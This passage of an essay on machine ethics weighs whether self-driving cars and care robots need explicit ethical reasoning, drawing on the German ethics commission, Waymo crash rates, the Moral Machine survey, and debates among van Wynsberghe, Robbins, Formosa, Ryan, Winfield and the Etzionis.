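In 2017, a commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published rules for automated driving that partly conflict with these preferences. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan point out in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* that the commission's first two principles concern safety for everyone. Under the rules, authorities should not license automated driving unless it promises to reduce harm. Like the Moral Machine's players, the commission put human life above animals. But it prohibited any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable accident, so a car may not spare a child because of her age.

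The commission also forbade offsetting victims against one another, but said that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. The difference is not entirely clear, because a car that always swerves towards the smaller group reduces injuries in general, yet the person it hits could fairly say that she was offset against the others.

A company can obey the ban on personal features by leaving them out of the software that responds to an unavoidable crash, so the ban reduces the need for ethical reasoning by the car. The ban doesn't apply to avoiding accidents, so the car can still slow down around children because they are likely to run into the road.

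### How often would a car face such a choice?

In a true dilemma of this kind, someone is killed or badly hurt whichever way the car goes, so nearly every dilemma should appear among a company's serious crashes. Waymo's cars had three crashes involving a serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles through June 2026. Even if all three had been dilemmas, that would be about one every 90 million miles. The count may miss a few cases, but dilemmas are rare.

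In the best-documented robotaxi incidents of 2025 and 2026, the cars could have acted better without sacrificing anyone else, unlike in the trolley problem. The car in Santa Monica could have been going slower, the cars in Austin could have waited for the school buses, and those caught in San Francisco's power cut could have waited at the curb.

Physics helps explain why these dilemmas are rare. Under the braking assumptions used earlier, a car going 30 mph stops in about 49 feet, so it faces a dilemma only if people appear closer than that. Even then, braking hard in the lane will usually be the better choice. Swerving uses some of the tyres' grip, which leaves less for braking, so the car may hit whoever is in its new path at a higher speed.

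Formosa and Ryan reply, correctly, that safer cars will face fewer dilemmas but will still face some. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year. If robotaxis drove all of those miles at Waymo's rate of serious crashes, they would have about 35,000 serious crashes a year. Even if only one in a thousand of those crashes involved a dilemma, there would be about 35 dilemmas a year.

Somebody therefore has to decide what cars should do in a dilemma, but it doesn't have to be the car. A company could have all its cars brake hard and stay in their lane. This policy also affects who gets hurt, but it is implicit ethics because the engineers choose it beforehand. Even some supporters of machine ethics accept this. In Poulsen, Byford and colleagues' *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), the philosopher Alejandro Rosas says that the law should constrain what cars do in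 trolley-type dilemmas, and that the cars should most likely be implicit agents.

The trolley problem also specifies outcomes that a car could only estimate. Formosa and Ryan imagine a simple explicit agent, a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves into the lane with fewer, though they themselves call this design simplistic. Suppose two people in one lane have seen the car and may jump clear, so each has a 30% chance of serious injury. One person in the other lane is facing away and has an 80% chance. The expected number of serious injuries is 0.6 in the first lane and 0.8 in the second, so a car that counts pedestrians would choose the lane with the higher expected harm. A planner that estimates each person's risk, like the one from Munich, would make the better choice.

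### Can a survey settle what is right?

LaCroix objects to some researchers' use of the Moral Machine as a benchmark, a dataset for scoring algorithms. A car then counts as ethical if it agrees with most players. But the score measures only how closely the car's decisions match people's opinions. If most players had preferred to spare executives over homeless people, that wouldn't have made it right to run over homeless people.

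Awad has said that the survey's purpose was to describe people's preferences. But a month after publishing it, he and two co-authors published a proposal to automate ethical decisions by aggregating people's opinions. Forty million decisions can make the description of people's preferences more precise without justifying the use of those preferences to automate ethical decisions. The players were also people with internet access who chose to play, so a larger sample would not necessarily be more representative.

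A person's preferences can also conflict. In a separate experiment, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that most respondents wanted other people's cars to sacrifice a passenger to save a greater number of pedestrians, but wanted their own cars to protect them. A survey can't show whether a car should follow the preferences people have as citizens or as buyers.

Public opinion is still relevant. Several answers may be defensible when a city decides how long traffic should wait behind a cautious car, and residents should have a say because they bear the delay and the risk. But they need to discuss real trade-offs like this one, which a game about failed brakes and pets doesn't cover.

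### Are the law and owners' choices enough?

Etzioni and Etzioni (2017), in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, argue that there is little need to teach machines ethics. Society has already settled many ethical questions by law, such as whether to stop at a stop sign, and a car only has to comply. The law leaves other choices to individuals, such as whether to buy cleaner fuel. For these choices, Etzioni and Etzioni propose an "ethics bot", a program that would infer an owner's values from their behaviour and instruct the car to follow them. Someone who buys recycled paper and donates to an environmental charity might get a car that turns its engine off at stops. Their example of a very simple ethics bot is the Nest thermostat, which observes a household for a week and then adjusts the heating to suit.

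They don't want cars to learn ethics by watching drivers in general, because the cars would learn whatever is common, including speeding and tailgating. They also think it is a mistake to design machines around trolley problems because, as lawyers say, hard cases make bad law. In the rare situations that neither the law nor the owner's values cover, they think the car should choose at random whom to harm, and no-fault insurance should compensate the victim.

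The first part of this proposal is sensible, since a car shouldn't deliberate about whether to stop for a school bus. But the law doesn't settle every choice that could seriously hurt someone, such as how much clear road a car needs before it crosses the centre line to pass a cyclist. It also doesn't help when obeying it would cause a crash, as with the branch on the highway.

Etzioni and Etzioni would let the ethics bot decide how much room to give pedestrians beyond the legal minimum. A pedestrian's safety would then depend partly on how considerate the approaching car's owner was. This is already true of human drivers, but that isn't a good reason to build the same dependence into a machine. The proposal is especially unsuitable for robotaxis, because a company owns the car and the passenger changes with every trip.

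Choosing at random is fair when either choice would harm the same number of people to the same degree. But if the choice is between killing one person and killing five, a coin toss would lead to three deaths on average.

Etzioni and Etzioni distinguish AI "partners", which assist people, from AI "minds", which replace them. They also concede that machines acting truly on their own would have to make moral decisions. Their example of a "mind" is Google's fully driverless car, the project that became Waymo. By their own distinction, their argument works better for a car with driver assistance than for a robotaxi.

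### Is a safe machine enough?

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examined the usual reasons for building machines that reason about ethics and found none sufficient. They proposed a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have this ability. Winfield replied in 2019 that a moratorium was premature because nobody had started to develop such robots commercially.

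Their main objection is that people already know how to stop machines from hurting anyone. Lawn mowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and people keep chainsaws out of daycare centres. If the aim is to prevent harm, they argue, engineers should make robots safe and call them "safe", because calling them "moral" encourages people to believe that the robots care about them.

Formosa and Ryan call the choice between safe and moral machines a false dichotomy. They agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, but describe three kinds of situation in which safety is not enough:

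- Someone will come to harm unless the machine acts. A safe robot won't push you into a river, but it won't try to pull you out either.
- The machine has to weigh one person's safety against another's, as a robotic triage nurse would if there wasn't enough medicine.
- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses her medicine.

Fabio Fossa, another contributor to the 2019 responses, gives an example of the third kind. A very ill patient with sound judgment decides to stop eating, but her care robot keeps feeding her without physically hurting her. The robot wrongs her even though it is working safely, which is a convincing answer to the claim that "moral" only means "safe".

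Formosa and Ryan add that the robot should judge the refusal by itself only when handing the decision to a human is impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. Cars often meet this condition, because a human has no time to decide in the last second before a crash, but their hardest decisions are mostly about safety. Care robots face many more conflicts between safety and other values, but there is usually time to call a nurse. The argument for an explicit agent is therefore strongest where a care robot works alone, perhaps at night in the home of someone who has no one to call.

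### Should engineers restrict the machine instead?

Supporters of explicit agents often say that complex machines need ethics because nobody can predict what they will do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that engineers can restrict where such machines work. Nobody can predict AlphaGo's next move, but this is harmless because AlphaGo can only play Go. Robbins later called this approach "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, washes dishes inside a box, so it can't hit anyone in the kitchen as a humanoid robot might.

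For cars, the box would be a road without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that people on other roads would be left with human drivers, who are more dangerous, and that an animal or a person could still get onto the closed road. Robotaxi companies restrict their cars to mapped areas and suitable weather, but the streets in those areas are full of people.

Winfield doesn't think complexity is a special reason to build explicit ethical agents, because every robot in the real world is somewhat unpredictable. Ethical reasoning can also make a machine harder to predict. Formosa and Ryan compare a simple bomb, which will explode unless it malfunctions, with a weapon that has ethical constraints and might not explode if it detects a child. The second weapon is better in that respect, even though it is less predictable.

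### Five other reasons

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject five more reasons for building explicit agents. Winfield agrees with them on some points, although he builds ethical robots.

| Reason | Van Wynsberghe and Robbins' objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit agents are inevitable | A machine can work in a life-or-death setting without a moral role. Corti, an AI that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, only advises the operator. | Formosa and Ryan: a car braking in an emergency has no time to consult a human. Winfield agrees that they are not inevitable. |
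| The public would trust them | It is inconsistent to expect a machine to be both unpredictable and trustworthy. | Formosa and Ryan: trust could rise or fall, depending on the machine and its use. Winfield is doubtful too, and thinks it matters more that robots can explain themselves. |
| They could refuse immoral orders | It is often unclear what counts as misuse, as when an elderly man asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine. | Formosa and Ryan: a human carer faces the same question, and a machine without ethics can't even consider it. |
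| They would reason better than people | There is no agreed standard of moral truth, and people might lose their own moral skills. | Formosa and Ryan: a car could weigh considerations in a split second, when a human could only react. Winfield disagrees, and calls it a fallacy that robots can resolve dilemmas better than humans. |
| Building them would teach people about ethics | Human morality depends on emotion, circumstances and evolution, so programming ethical theories won't explain it. | Formosa and Ryan: the MedEthEx program revealed a principle that experts had followed but never stated. Winfield has also gained insights from his robots. |

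The last reason is a good one for researching ethical robots, but not for selling them. A moratorium on sales would still let Winfield study them in his laboratory, where he thinks they belong for now.

The idea that explicit agents would prevent misuse has a more serious problem. Winfield and a colleague showed that changing less than one line of code could make an ethical robot competitive or aggressive. To protect people, a robot needs information about what would hurt them, and someone who tampers with the robot can use that information to hurt them. A robot that stops for every obstacle is less useful to an attacker because it doesn't have that information.

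How much moral skill people might lose depends on how many decisions they hand over to machines. Formosa and Ryan think it would be perverse to make worse decisions just to keep in practice. Their argument is persuasive for emergency braking, which gives drivers little chance to practise moral judgment anyway, but less so for looking after a parent, because people learn what others need partly by caring for them.

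### What divides the two sides?

Much of the disagreement is about how far designers can foresee the situations a machine will meet. When they can foresee a situation, such as a street full of children outside a school, they can make the ethical judgment themselves and test the result. Rosas thinks today's care robots can manage with built-in rules, and that explicit ethics will become necessary when robots can learn about any subject and move around freely. That was a distant prospect in 2019. Robots that take instructions from a general-purpose language model, as AutoRT's did, are closer to that point, because their designers can't list the tasks people will ask for.

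The two sides also disagree about whether "moral" adds anything to "safe". It does if "safe" means only few injuries in total, because a fleet can reduce total injuries while raising the risk to wheelchair users. If "safe" also included a fair distribution of risk, engineers would have to represent fairness in the software, or at least test for it, even if they didn't call it "moral".

The hardest disagreement is over who may choose the values. Some critics argue that nobody should program ethics into machines until people agree about ethics. Formosa and Ryan reply that people already make decisions without complete agreement. Susan and Michael Anderson, who built MedEthEx, are more cautious and say that machines should not act autonomously where there is no consensus about the right behaviour. This rule could work for a care robot, which can leave a disputed decision to a nurse, but it is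 much harder to apply to a car, which has to do something when a disputed case arises in traffic.

Adam Poulsen, lead author of the 2019 responses, suggests letting the user choose within limits that protect everyone. An automated wheelchair could let an impatient user steer and set the speed, but take back control if he was about to hit somebody. This works because the user bears most of the consequences of his choices. A robotaxi passenger's choices would also affect pedestrians and cyclists, so the government has a better claim to set the limits there.

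An explicit agent could be easier to regulate. If its planner sets a number for the weight of a cyclist's risk relative to a passenger's, a regulator can ask for the number, publish it and order the company to change it. In a car that has learned its behaviour from data, the same judgment may be spread across millions of parameters, and a regulator would have to infer it from how the car drives.
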